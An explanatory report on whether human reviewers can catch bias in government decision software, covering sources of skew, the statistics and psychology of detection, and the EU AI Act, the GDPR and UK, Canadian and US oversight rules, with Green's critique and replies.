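# Human review as a safeguard against machine bias in government decisions

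## Where bias enters government decision systems and what reviewers are asked to do

A decision system is software that makes, scores or recommends an official decision about a person. Governments use these systems to choose which benefit claims to investigate, which migrants to detain, which reports of child neglect to follow up and which passport applications to accept. Some systems use a model that developers fitted to old records, while others use fixed rules that officials wrote. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, covers both kinds, which is sensible because a fixed rule can treat a group unfairly just as a learned one can.

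Governments usually respond to worries about unfairness by having an official, the reviewer, check the system's output on a case before it takes effect. The reviewer can accept the output or change it. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. Governments hope that overrides will catch machine-invoked bias, which is a systematic skew in official decisions that comes from the system's output and not from the official's own judgment. Prejudice among caseworkers is an old problem. The newer question is whether caseworkers can detect a skew that comes from software, and whether they act on it if they can.

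### From records to appeal

A hypothetical city pays rent subsidies and wants to find the claims it has overpaid. It starts with claim forms, tax data, addresses and the results of earlier investigations. A developer fits a model to several thousand past claims whose outcomes the city knows, by finding the weights on income, household size, address and other factors that best separate overpaid claims from correct ones. A city without a developer can write rules instead, such as adding ten points for a late claim. Either way, the software gives each new claim a score from 0 to 100. The city picks a cut-off, in this case 70, and claims that score above it go to a caseworker with a flag.

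The caseworker opens the file, sees the score and perhaps some reasons for it, and reads the rest of the file. She can clear the claim or stop the payment. If she stops it, the claimant gets a letter and may appeal to another official or a judge, who reviews the case again.

The EDPS points out that by the time a caseworker sees a recommendation, the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from it. If an official accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is effectively automatic. The briefing's example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

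The reviewer is usually also the person who relies on the system for their daily work. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, makes this point about software that advises professionals. The two roles can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness, when the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper.

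### Four sources of skew

Data selection is the choice of which people, records and characteristics a system learns from or scores. An unrepresentative choice produces a skew. Suppose the city's investigators spent the past five years visiting mostly one immigrant district, and found overpayments there because that is where they looked. A model trained on their files will put a high weight on addresses in that district, even if claimants elsewhere make just as many mistakes. The skew enters when the developer assembles the training records, before any caseworker opens a file. Tech Policy Press' *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* says of welfare fraud models that agencies have watched poor and minority populations more closely, and that the resulting records are then treated as evidence of higher risk. If the model's flags decide where investigators go next, their new findings go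 into the next version of the model, creating a feedback loop in which an early skew persists or grows.

Even if the city leaves nationality out of the data, bias can still enter through a proxy, a seemingly neutral characteristic that is correlated with a protected one. Distance from the parental home, for example, can be a proxy for migration background. In the *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), the US Department of Justice and other federal agencies named such correlations as a source of discrimination, along with datasets that are unrepresentative or carry historical bias. They added that the inner workings of many systems are unclear to most people, sometimes including the developer.

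Data manipulation is the deliberate alteration of the records a system learns from or uses. For example, an inspector with a monthly quota might write up home visits that never took place, choosing tenants on one housing estate because they seldom complain. His reports look like everyone else's. They can distort the weights the software applies to everybody if it is trained on them, and an individual claimant's score if they are in that claimant's current record.

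Forgery is a false document, image or identity that someone submits as genuine in an individual case. It enters late, with the application. For example, a claimant submits a payslip he made from a large employer's template, and the software accepts it because the layout matches. A single forged payslip is fraud rather than group bias, but it becomes part of a group bias when the software accepts forged payslips in a familiar layout and rejects genuine handwritten ones from small family firms, where recent immigrants more often work.

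Programmed bias is a skew that someone deliberately wrote into a system's rules, weights or permitted outputs. For example, a deputy mayor who wants fewer foreign claimants might tell the developer to add fifteen points to the score of anyone born abroad, or to remove "no action" from the results the software can return for them. This bias enters at the scoring step, so it can occur even if the records have no flaws.

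These sources leave very different traces in a single file. A caseworker might notice that the employer's tax number on a forged payslip does not exist. An invented home visit may contradict something else in the file, such as a hospital letter showing that the tenant was in a ward that day. Unrepresentative training data and a secret fifteen points leave nothing odd in the file, because the address and income are right and the score is exactly what the formula gives. To detect them, a caseworker would have to know the formula or compare a great many files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists spotting malicious manipulation among the tasks of human oversight, along with detecting inaccurate outputs and making judgments about fairness. These tasks are demanding for someone who has never seen the training records.

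### One case, many cases and appeals

Governments vary in how strict their requirements for reviewers are. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three components in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act takes a similar approach. Most of these texts assume an official who reviews one case at a time.

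Unlike the review of individual cases, aggregate monitoring compares outcomes across groups over many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone halts or changes a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch how the system behaves over many tasks and retrain or redesign it. They add a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts. In their scheme, checking fairness between groups uses days or weeks of data and serves to prevent future harm. A caseworker can therefore help an individual claimant but cannot change the model. Analysts can get the model changed, but usually only after decision letters have gone out.

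An appeal also reviews only one case, but it happens after the decision and only if the person affected asks for it. Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means and knowledge to appeal, and that a remedy can be slow even for those who do. Appeals also give officials a skewed view of the system. If one group seldom appeals, officials seldom see its cases again, and the system can appear to treat that group well. But an appeal can add facts that were never in the file, because the claimant knows where she was on the day of the supposed home visit.

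People asked to oversee an AI system tend to check cases one by one, even when that can't work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists twenty minutes to check an AI model's marks on 82 student answers, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every one, and they found this ineffective and frustrating.

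### Two measures of bias

Anyone looking for a skew between groups has to decide what an even result would be. One measure compares flag rates, the share of each group that the system flags. The other compares wrongful flag rates, the share the system flags among people in each group whose claims are in order.

Comparing groups by how often the software flags correct claims can give a different result from comparing them by how often it flags any claim. Suppose a city has two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 100 overpaid claims in group A and 200 in group B. The software flags every overpaid claim, plus one in ten of the correct ones. It therefore flags 100 + 90 = 190 people in group A and 200 + 80 = 280 in group B. The system treats the groups equally by the first measure, since the wrongful flag rate is 10% in both, but not by the second, since the overall flag rates are 19% and 28%. To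 equalise the overall rates, the city would have to flag more people with correct claims in group A or miss some overpayments in group B.

Calculating the wrongful flag rate requires knowing which claims were in order, and the city knows this mostly from its own investigations. If investigators looked harder at group B, the figure of 200 may be a result of that closer scrutiny. Flag rates have the modest advantage that anyone with the list of flags and the group sizes can compute them.

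According to *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), someone must choose a standard of fairness before unfairness can be detected. It is not obvious who should choose it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that sells software for selecting job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups as the benchmark of fairness. It is unclear whether a reviewer at the employer that buys the software must accept that benchmark, and without an agreed benchmark the reviewer has no firm basis for calling an output biased.

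### Why one file rarely shows a skew

Suppose the system wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in the larger group and 15% in the smaller one. This is a serious difference, half as many wrongful flags again. How many cases does it take to see it? The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so a system with no real difference would trigger a false alarm one time in twenty. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the comparison would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 683 cases per group.

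A caseworker who sees 20 files a day, a fifth of them from the smaller group, would need about 171 working days, roughly eight months, to see 683 files from that group. The formula assumes groups of equal size, and using all the extra files she sees from the larger group would cut the wait to about 118 days. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that every file belongs to an honest claimant, that she keeps a tally, and that the model doesn't change. She must also learn which flags were wrong, and she may never find out if she stops a payment and the claimant doesn't appeal.

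It also assumes that she sees the claims the system did not flag. Often she won't, and without them she cannot work out either rate. People do not seem to compensate for such gaps. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that judgments of discrimination change depending on whether people see who was accepted or who was rejected. Participants overlooked information they could have inferred but were not shown, and they expected the groups to be equal in whichever set they saw.

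Reviewers can correct some errors by looking at a single file. If the software has read a yearly bonus of 1,200 euros as monthly income, a competent caseworker can see the mistake on the payslip and fix it, even on her first day. She may also reduce a bias without knowing it exists. For example, if the software makes this mistake mostly with payslips from an industry where most workers are migrants, catching and correcting each instance helps those workers as much as a statistical report would.

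Older experiments on pay discrimination fit the same pattern. Gilbert, in *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, describes studies in which students received data on a hypothetical company that discriminated by sex across all ten of its departments. Students who saw the data in one large table were much more likely to spot the discrimination than those who saw the departments one at a time. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* reports that participants easily detected discrimination when the better-qualified sex earned less within a single department, but had more difficulty when no department showed such a reversal. If men in one department are slightly better qualified and much better paid, the pay gap looks defensible, and the excess becomes clear only when the departments are compared.

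Tables that cover more decisions can also mislead. Suppose the northern office approves 80 of 100 men and 18 of 20 women, while the southern office approves 10 of 20 men and 60 of 100 women. Women have the higher approval rate in both offices, at 90% against 80% in the north and 60% against 50% in the south. Across the city, however, men have the higher rate, at 75% against 65%, because most women applied at the stricter southern office. People monitoring for bias need to know whether to compare rates within each office or across the city.

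### Review as signal detection

Signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments on whether people can hear a faint tone, is psychologists' standard way of describing this kind of search. In this theory, each case gives a reviewer some impression of how likely the output is to be biased or wrong, and she objects when that impression passes her threshold. Objecting to a bad output is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Objecting to a sound output is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection.

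How often a reviewer accepts bad outputs or objects to sound ones depends on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell the two apart with the information she has, and her threshold, which is how suspicious an output must look before she objects. If she lowers her threshold, she will catch more bad outputs but also object to more sound ones, without getting any better at telling them apart. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because telling staff to be more suspicious lowers their threshold without improving their sensitivity.

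An accuracy figure is little help in judging a reviewer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about how researchers evaluate people who work with AI advice. Two caseworkers might review the same 100 flagged files, 50 of them wrongly flagged. One objects to 40 of the wrongful flags and 10 of the sound ones, while the other objects to 30 of the wrongful flags and none of the sound ones. Both are right about 80 files, but the first leaves 10 honest claimants without their money and the second leaves 20.

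Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, measured both quantities in people who were looking for discrimination. The participants were lay people recruited online. They first practised a merit rule, under which an employee deserved a pay rise if the average of three scores was above 3.5, until they had correctly predicted 18 of 20 consecutive decisions. They then reviewed 256 decisions by a company panel, one at a time, each with a portrait, a name and the three scores, and marked the ones that looked biased. In the first study, the panel denied rises to half of the deserving women and granted rises to half of the undeserving men.

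The 247 people in that study did well, though they leaned towards calling decisions unbiased. On the usual reading of the model, their average sensitivity and threshold imply that they caught roughly three-quarters of the unjust decisions and wrongly questioned about one in six of the just ones. They were more likely to suspect a refusal than an approval, whether or not the employee deserved it. Favouritism therefore got less scrutiny than harm, although bias can take either form.

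A second study reversed the panel's bias so that it favoured women. Participants partly noticed the change, which is evidence that people who review single cases can detect a pattern across them. In a third study, the panel was equally unfair to both sexes, but participants' expectations still influenced their judgements, and they rated deserving women as losing out more often than deserving men, at 3.29 against 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 6.

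This result should give governments some reassurance, but the study's conditions made bias easier to detect. Jakob and colleagues gave participants a clear rule for the right answer, told them to look for bias, and showed them all 256 cases in a session of about fifty minutes. The panel also refused half of the deserving women and none of the deserving men. Detecting a gap that wide takes about eight cases per group, according to the sample-size formula, which is crude at such small numbers but gives the right order of magnitude. A caseworker looking for a difference between 10% and 15%, with no rule for who deserves approval and no feedback, has a far harder job.

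### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer needs more than the ability to detect bias. Sterz and colleagues propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A caseworker who can clear a claim has this power, but one whose objections go into a mailbox nobody reads has a "pseudo-option". The EDPS gives an example from 2020, when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

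Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help. Bias from data selection or programming weakens this condition, so the caseworker in the rent office may have full authority to override the system but never see a reason to do so.

Self-control means the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can take it away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Fitting intentions means the person wants to reduce the risks. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist overseeing a university admissions system who has power, knowledge and self-control, but makes things worse by overwriting the outputs that rank people of colour highly.

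One account holds that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. If a city gives its caseworkers no way of learning about a skew in the training records, then on this account the caseworkers are not responsible for missing it, even if they signed off on the decisions. The account deliberately does not specify how much of each condition is enough, on the grounds that this depends on the setting. That is reasonable, but it leaves an agency free to declare its own arrangements sufficient.

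Automation bias and selective adherence can undermine even a reviewer who has the authority and information to correct a system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, describe it as undue deference, in which people disregard contradictory information from other sources or do not look for more. Selective adherence is following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with one's own stereotypes or preferences. Experimental results are mixed on how common either is among officials. Automation bias would let any bias in the system pass into the final decisions. Selective adherence can also produce uneven decisions when the system's errors fall evenly across groups, because the official corrects the errors for one group but not the other.

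## What the EU AI Act and similar rules ask of human reviewers

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, sets out what a human reviewer should be able to do. The relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include much of the software public authorities use to decide on benefits, asylum claims and criminal investigations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of the AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act splits responsibility between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. In the rent-subsidy example, the software firm is the provider and the city is the deployer. If city staff had built the model, the city would be both.

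The Act applies only to software that infers how to produce its outputs. A recital (an explanatory note in the preamble) excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote. A model fitted to past claims therefore falls under the Act, while a points table that officials wrote by hand probably doesn't, although it can be just as unfair.

### The duties in Article 14

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets the reviewer do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate". It places no duty on the reviewer herself, in the consolidated text of July 2026 reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Article 26, as given on the Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

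The reviewer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. Monitoring helps with a sudden fault, such as a broken data feed that doubles the number of flags in a week, but much less with a constant bias. If the software has scored one district too high since the city installed it, the reviewer will see no change from week to week. The reviewer's best hope is that the provider has looked for the problem and disclosed it in the instructions.

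She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Interpretation is difficult partly because a score of 80 out of 100 need not mean an 80% chance of overpayment. Suppose that of 100 claims with that score, only 30 turn out to be overpaid. A caseworker who knows this will read the file differently from one who doesn't. But the 30% average may hide differences between districts. If 50 of the claims come from the district that investigators used to favour and 10 of those were overpaid, the rate there is 20%. The other 20 overpaid claims are then among the 50 from elsewhere, where the rate is 40%.

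The clearest requirement is that reviewers be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14 gives no guidance on when they should do so, and does not require anyone to count how often they do.

Finally, the caseworker must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This wording suits a factory machine better than a benefits office, where halting the scoring software would force the city to either pay every claim unchecked or make all new claimants wait. Waiting is not safe for a tenant whose rent is due. In practice, someone senior to the caseworker will decide whether to stop the system. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the supervising authority,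 and suspend use.

Article 14 adds a check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where governments have most use for the technology. The requirement does not cover software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as in an ordinary passport check.

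A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the same resemblances mislead them both, that figure stays close to 30%. Green cites a study in which London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Officers who all trust the system that much are unlikely to make independent errors.

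### Which articles deal with which skew

Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements". So the earlier articles determine how much risk the reviewer is meant to deal with.

The AI Act covers data selection most fully. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data sets used to train and test a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must examine them for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where the system's outputs influence its later inputs in a feedback loop. It must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. In the rent office, the software firm would have to ask why most of the investigated addresses are in one immigrant district.

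The weakness is the word "sufficiently". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. A provider that chose a lenient measure of fairness could therefore examine its data and report in good faith that it had found no bias.

Checking for bias also requires knowing who belongs to which group, but data protection law restricts the use of information on ethnicity, religion or health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, eased this restriction. It inserts an Article 4a, which allows deployers as well as providers to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The preamble gives the example of biased scoring tools for public permits and licences, which can keep certain groups from public services.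 Deployers and providers may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, is inadequate. They may not pass it to other parties, and they must delete it once the bias is corrected. On its face, the ban on sharing would keep the data from an outside researcher. Under the article, deployers have no obligation to look for bias in this way.

Even so, Article 4a may help the rent office more than anything in Article 14. In about nine working days, a team of twenty sees the files that would take one caseworker eight months to see. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them, so the data for aggregate monitoring will often exist. The logs usually lack the claimant's group, which Article 4a lets the city add.

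Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers data manipulation. It requires measures, where appropriate, against "data poisoning", meaning attacks that try to manipulate the training data (European Commission, *Article 15*). Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 refers to unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but the inspector who invents home visits to fill his quota is an authorised insider. He isn't attacking the software, and may not know that anyone will train a model on his reports. Article 10's requirement to consider the origin of the data fits his case better, provided the provider questions the city's own records.

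The rules contain little about forgery. Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions inputs designed to make a model err, but that phrase usually refers to inputs that exploit the way a model computes, such as an image with changes too slight for a person to notice. A fake payslip is made to look real to people as well, and catching it remains part of the caseworker's ordinary job.

The AI Act has no article specifically on programmed bias. Apart from outright bans, such as the one on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling, it relies on providers to test for discrimination, which works if they are honest. If a city builds its own model and includes the deputy mayor's fifteen points, the people who must examine the system for bias work for the person who ordered the bias. A city that substantially modifies a vendor's system also takes on the provider's duties, and the vendor must then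 give it technical documentation and information about known limitations.

Outsiders have a better chance of learning the weights here. The amended Article 77 lets national bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products. If somebody had recorded the fifteen points, these bodies could read the weights instead of guessing at them from decisions.

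### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, Articles 10, 14, 15 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, policing and migration. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The duties generally apply to a system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterward. Public authorities must make these systems comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, a deadline that was already in the original Act. A welfare office that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the duties apply, while an office that starts in January 2028 must comply at once.

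The EU justified the delay by pointing to missing technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and another in August. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus but, unlike most defenders of oversight, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly provide extra time.

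Before the Omnibus, employers had to ensure that staff who work with AI, including reviewers, had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Employers now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement that reviewers of high-risk systems be competent remains, but it too will not apply until the new date.

### Decisions made "solely" by machine

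Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions based on a contract, on consent or on a law that authorises them. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

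Such laws cover decisions that are "solely" automated. Green argues that, at least by the letter of such laws, any nominal human involvement takes a decision outside them. An agency then has a reason to add an official who approves whatever the software proposes. European data protection authorities saw the problem early, and in their guidance they call for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

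In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about her data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would say it had decided nothing.

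The ruling puts more weight on how much the score determined the decision than on whether a person took part. An agency could hardly defend itself by pointing to a caseworker who follows the software in 98 of 100 cases. But frequent agreement does not prove that the reviewer is deferring to the software, because a careful reviewer would also usually agree with a system that is mostly right. The case also concerned a private score that one organisation sold to another, so it is less clear how the reasoning applies when a single government department both computes and reviews the score.

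The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote its rules on solely automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also lets organisations automate significant decisions more freely unless they use sensitive data, as long as they inform people, let them make representations and give them access to a human who can intervene. For many decisions, British law therefore now requires access to a human afterwards rather than human involvement beforehand.

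Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers federal agencies, assigns each system one of four impact levels. Green, citing the 2021 text, reports that at the two highest levels the process must include specific points of human intervention and a human must make the final decision. The directive also requires agencies to test for unintended bias before launch. Combining testing with human review is sensible because the test can find bias that the official making the final decision would miss.

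### American rules for agencies and vendors

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. As with the SCHUFA test, a system can still fall into this category when a caseworker signs the decision. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a route of appeal. They had to stop using systems that did not comply, though an agency's chief AI officer could grant waivers.

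The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that specifically told agencies to assess effects on equity and mitigate algorithmic discrimination. The new memorandum keeps the human reviewer but drops that instruction. A federal reviewer can therefore have the authority to intervene even though no one has compared groups for her.

Another American rule, the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* that President Trump signed in July 2025, comes closest to a ban on programmed bias. Under the order, agencies may buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it follows two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 OMB issued guidance on writing the principles into contracts, including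 the documentation vendors must supply and a channel for users to report bad outputs. A vendor that breaches the terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

The duty rests on the vendor. Officials who use the model may report an output, but nobody expects them to correct a slant case by case. It is reasonable to put the duty on the vendor, which knows what instructions it gave the model. The order's definition of bias is contentious, however. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so a vendor might worry that reducing a skew against a minority could look like a breach. The order covers only language models, so it would not apply to fifteen extra points in a benefits score. It also does not limit a skew that the government itself requires.

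### Green's case against relying on review

Green drew the components of "meaningful" oversight from a survey of 41 policies. It covers 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Green also uses the survey to make a broader criticism, arguing that these policies have two flaws, the second of which depends on the first.

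Green argues first that people cannot do what the policies require. Reviewers are commonly allowed to override algorithms already, but they mostly do it badly. Judges in several US jurisdictions, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations do not reliably help. In experiments, they led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, and in one study, showing people how a model worked made them worse at catching its errors. People also struggle to weigh all the relevant information, because automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a tool's errors, but treats this as an exception.

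The second flaw is that the requirement makes matters worse by lending respectability to systems that should not be in use. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases and relied on judges' discretion to contain them. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, so there is no reason to consult it.

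Human review also lets an agency take credit for its software while shifting blame for the software's mistakes onto the staff who use it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief called their investigative work "sloppy". Yet the chief and the companies had chosen to introduce a technology that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

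Green concedes that better training and design might help, and mentions asking officials for a preliminary judgement before they see the score. He doubts that such changes can go far enough, partly because agencies adopt algorithms because they are more accurate than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the algorithms' accuracy. He adds that even perfect reviewers would not justify a system with an unjust purpose, and might make it harder to oppose.

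His alternative, "institutional oversight", has two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify the system in writing, addressing whether the use crosses a red line, how much individual discretion the decision needs, and how trustworthy the algorithm is given the stakes. People should decide alone if discretion matters a great deal and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If discretion matters little and the algorithm is reliable, the agency can rely mostly on the software, and too much human involvement could lower quality. In mixed cases, people should decide unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The experiments would involve lay people first, then practitioners. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the system afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

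The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report before the agency could use the system. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final rule addresses them.

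### Replies to Green

The AI Act does not rely on human review alone. Article 14 presents review as a measure for remaining risks, and in IAPP's trade article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, governance practitioners say it is not meant as a catch-all. Green surveyed the Act when it was still a proposal. The final text also imposes duties on data, security, monitoring and suspension, several of which apply across many cases. Green counts only judgement at the moment of a specific output as human oversight, so his evidence does not count against these other measures.

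This answers the criticism that such laws require the impossible, but only for laws that combine human review with other safeguards. A rule that only forbids "solely" automated decisions has no such safeguards. The answer also depends on the safeguards working, and in the EU they are all due to take effect on the same date in 2027.

Another reply is that much of the evidence compares the accuracy of people's overrides with that of the algorithm across all cases. A reviewer can do badly on this comparison and still be the only one who notices that the software has counted a yearly bonus as monthly income. Averaging over all overrides hides the difference between correcting a visible mistake in a file and second-guessing a prediction. An agency could let reviewers override freely to correct such mistakes but require written reasons when they disagree with a prediction. That would keep much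 of the benefit of review without assuming that caseworkers can sense bias in a formula.

Green's own scheme would not catch every source of skew either. Council members who read test results by group can spot unrepresentative data more easily than a caseworker can, but they have no such advantage in spotting fifteen points that someone adds after the vote. They might also approve a skew that most of their voters like. Still, his demand that agencies test the reviewer and the software together before launch seems hard to argue against. None of the 41 policies required such a test, and without one a government has no grounds for telling the public that review works.

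### Can a duty to be aware of automation bias be enforced?

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier examine Article 14, the one place where the Act acknowledges that reviewers are fallible. To their knowledge, it is the first norm in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and the drafting history barely explains the choice. The Act does not mention selective adherence, which matters at least as much for discrimination.

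Their first objection is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties, because only the provider must enable awareness of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, tiredness, training and whether staff have to answer for outcomes, most of which the deployer controls. A software firm can put a warning on every screen, but it can't stop the city from doubling each caseworker's files. Article 26 requires the city to provide competent people and "necessary support", which might include a manageable workload, but it does not mention automation bias.

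Enforcement is harder still, because a regulator cannot tell from a single decision whether a reviewer deferred too much, and for many decisions it is difficult or impossible to establish the true, unbiased outcome for comparison. Suppose a regulator had the rent office hide the score on a random half of its flagged files, and caseworkers stopped 60 of 100 claims when they could see the score and 40 of 100 when they couldn't. The score clearly influences them, but the twenty extra claims might be real overpayments that they would otherwise have missed, in which case they were right to rely on it. The regulator can call the difference automation bias only if it knows which claims were in order. A rent office can find this out with enough investigation, but an asylum authority may never learn whether it was right to send someone home.

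Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notification requirement, because a regulator can easily check whether a warning exists. They argue for reading Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias. American efforts against racial and gender bias in courts offer some models, such as slowing decisions down, simplifying tasks and recording decisions so that patterns can emerge. Such records would also be more useful for a regulator to inspect than a warning screen.

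A provider anxious to comply might design its system to make reviewers doubt its outputs, and they would then reject sound ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may tolerate such errors to keep people in charge, but claimants bear part of the harm when nervous officials reverse correct approvals.

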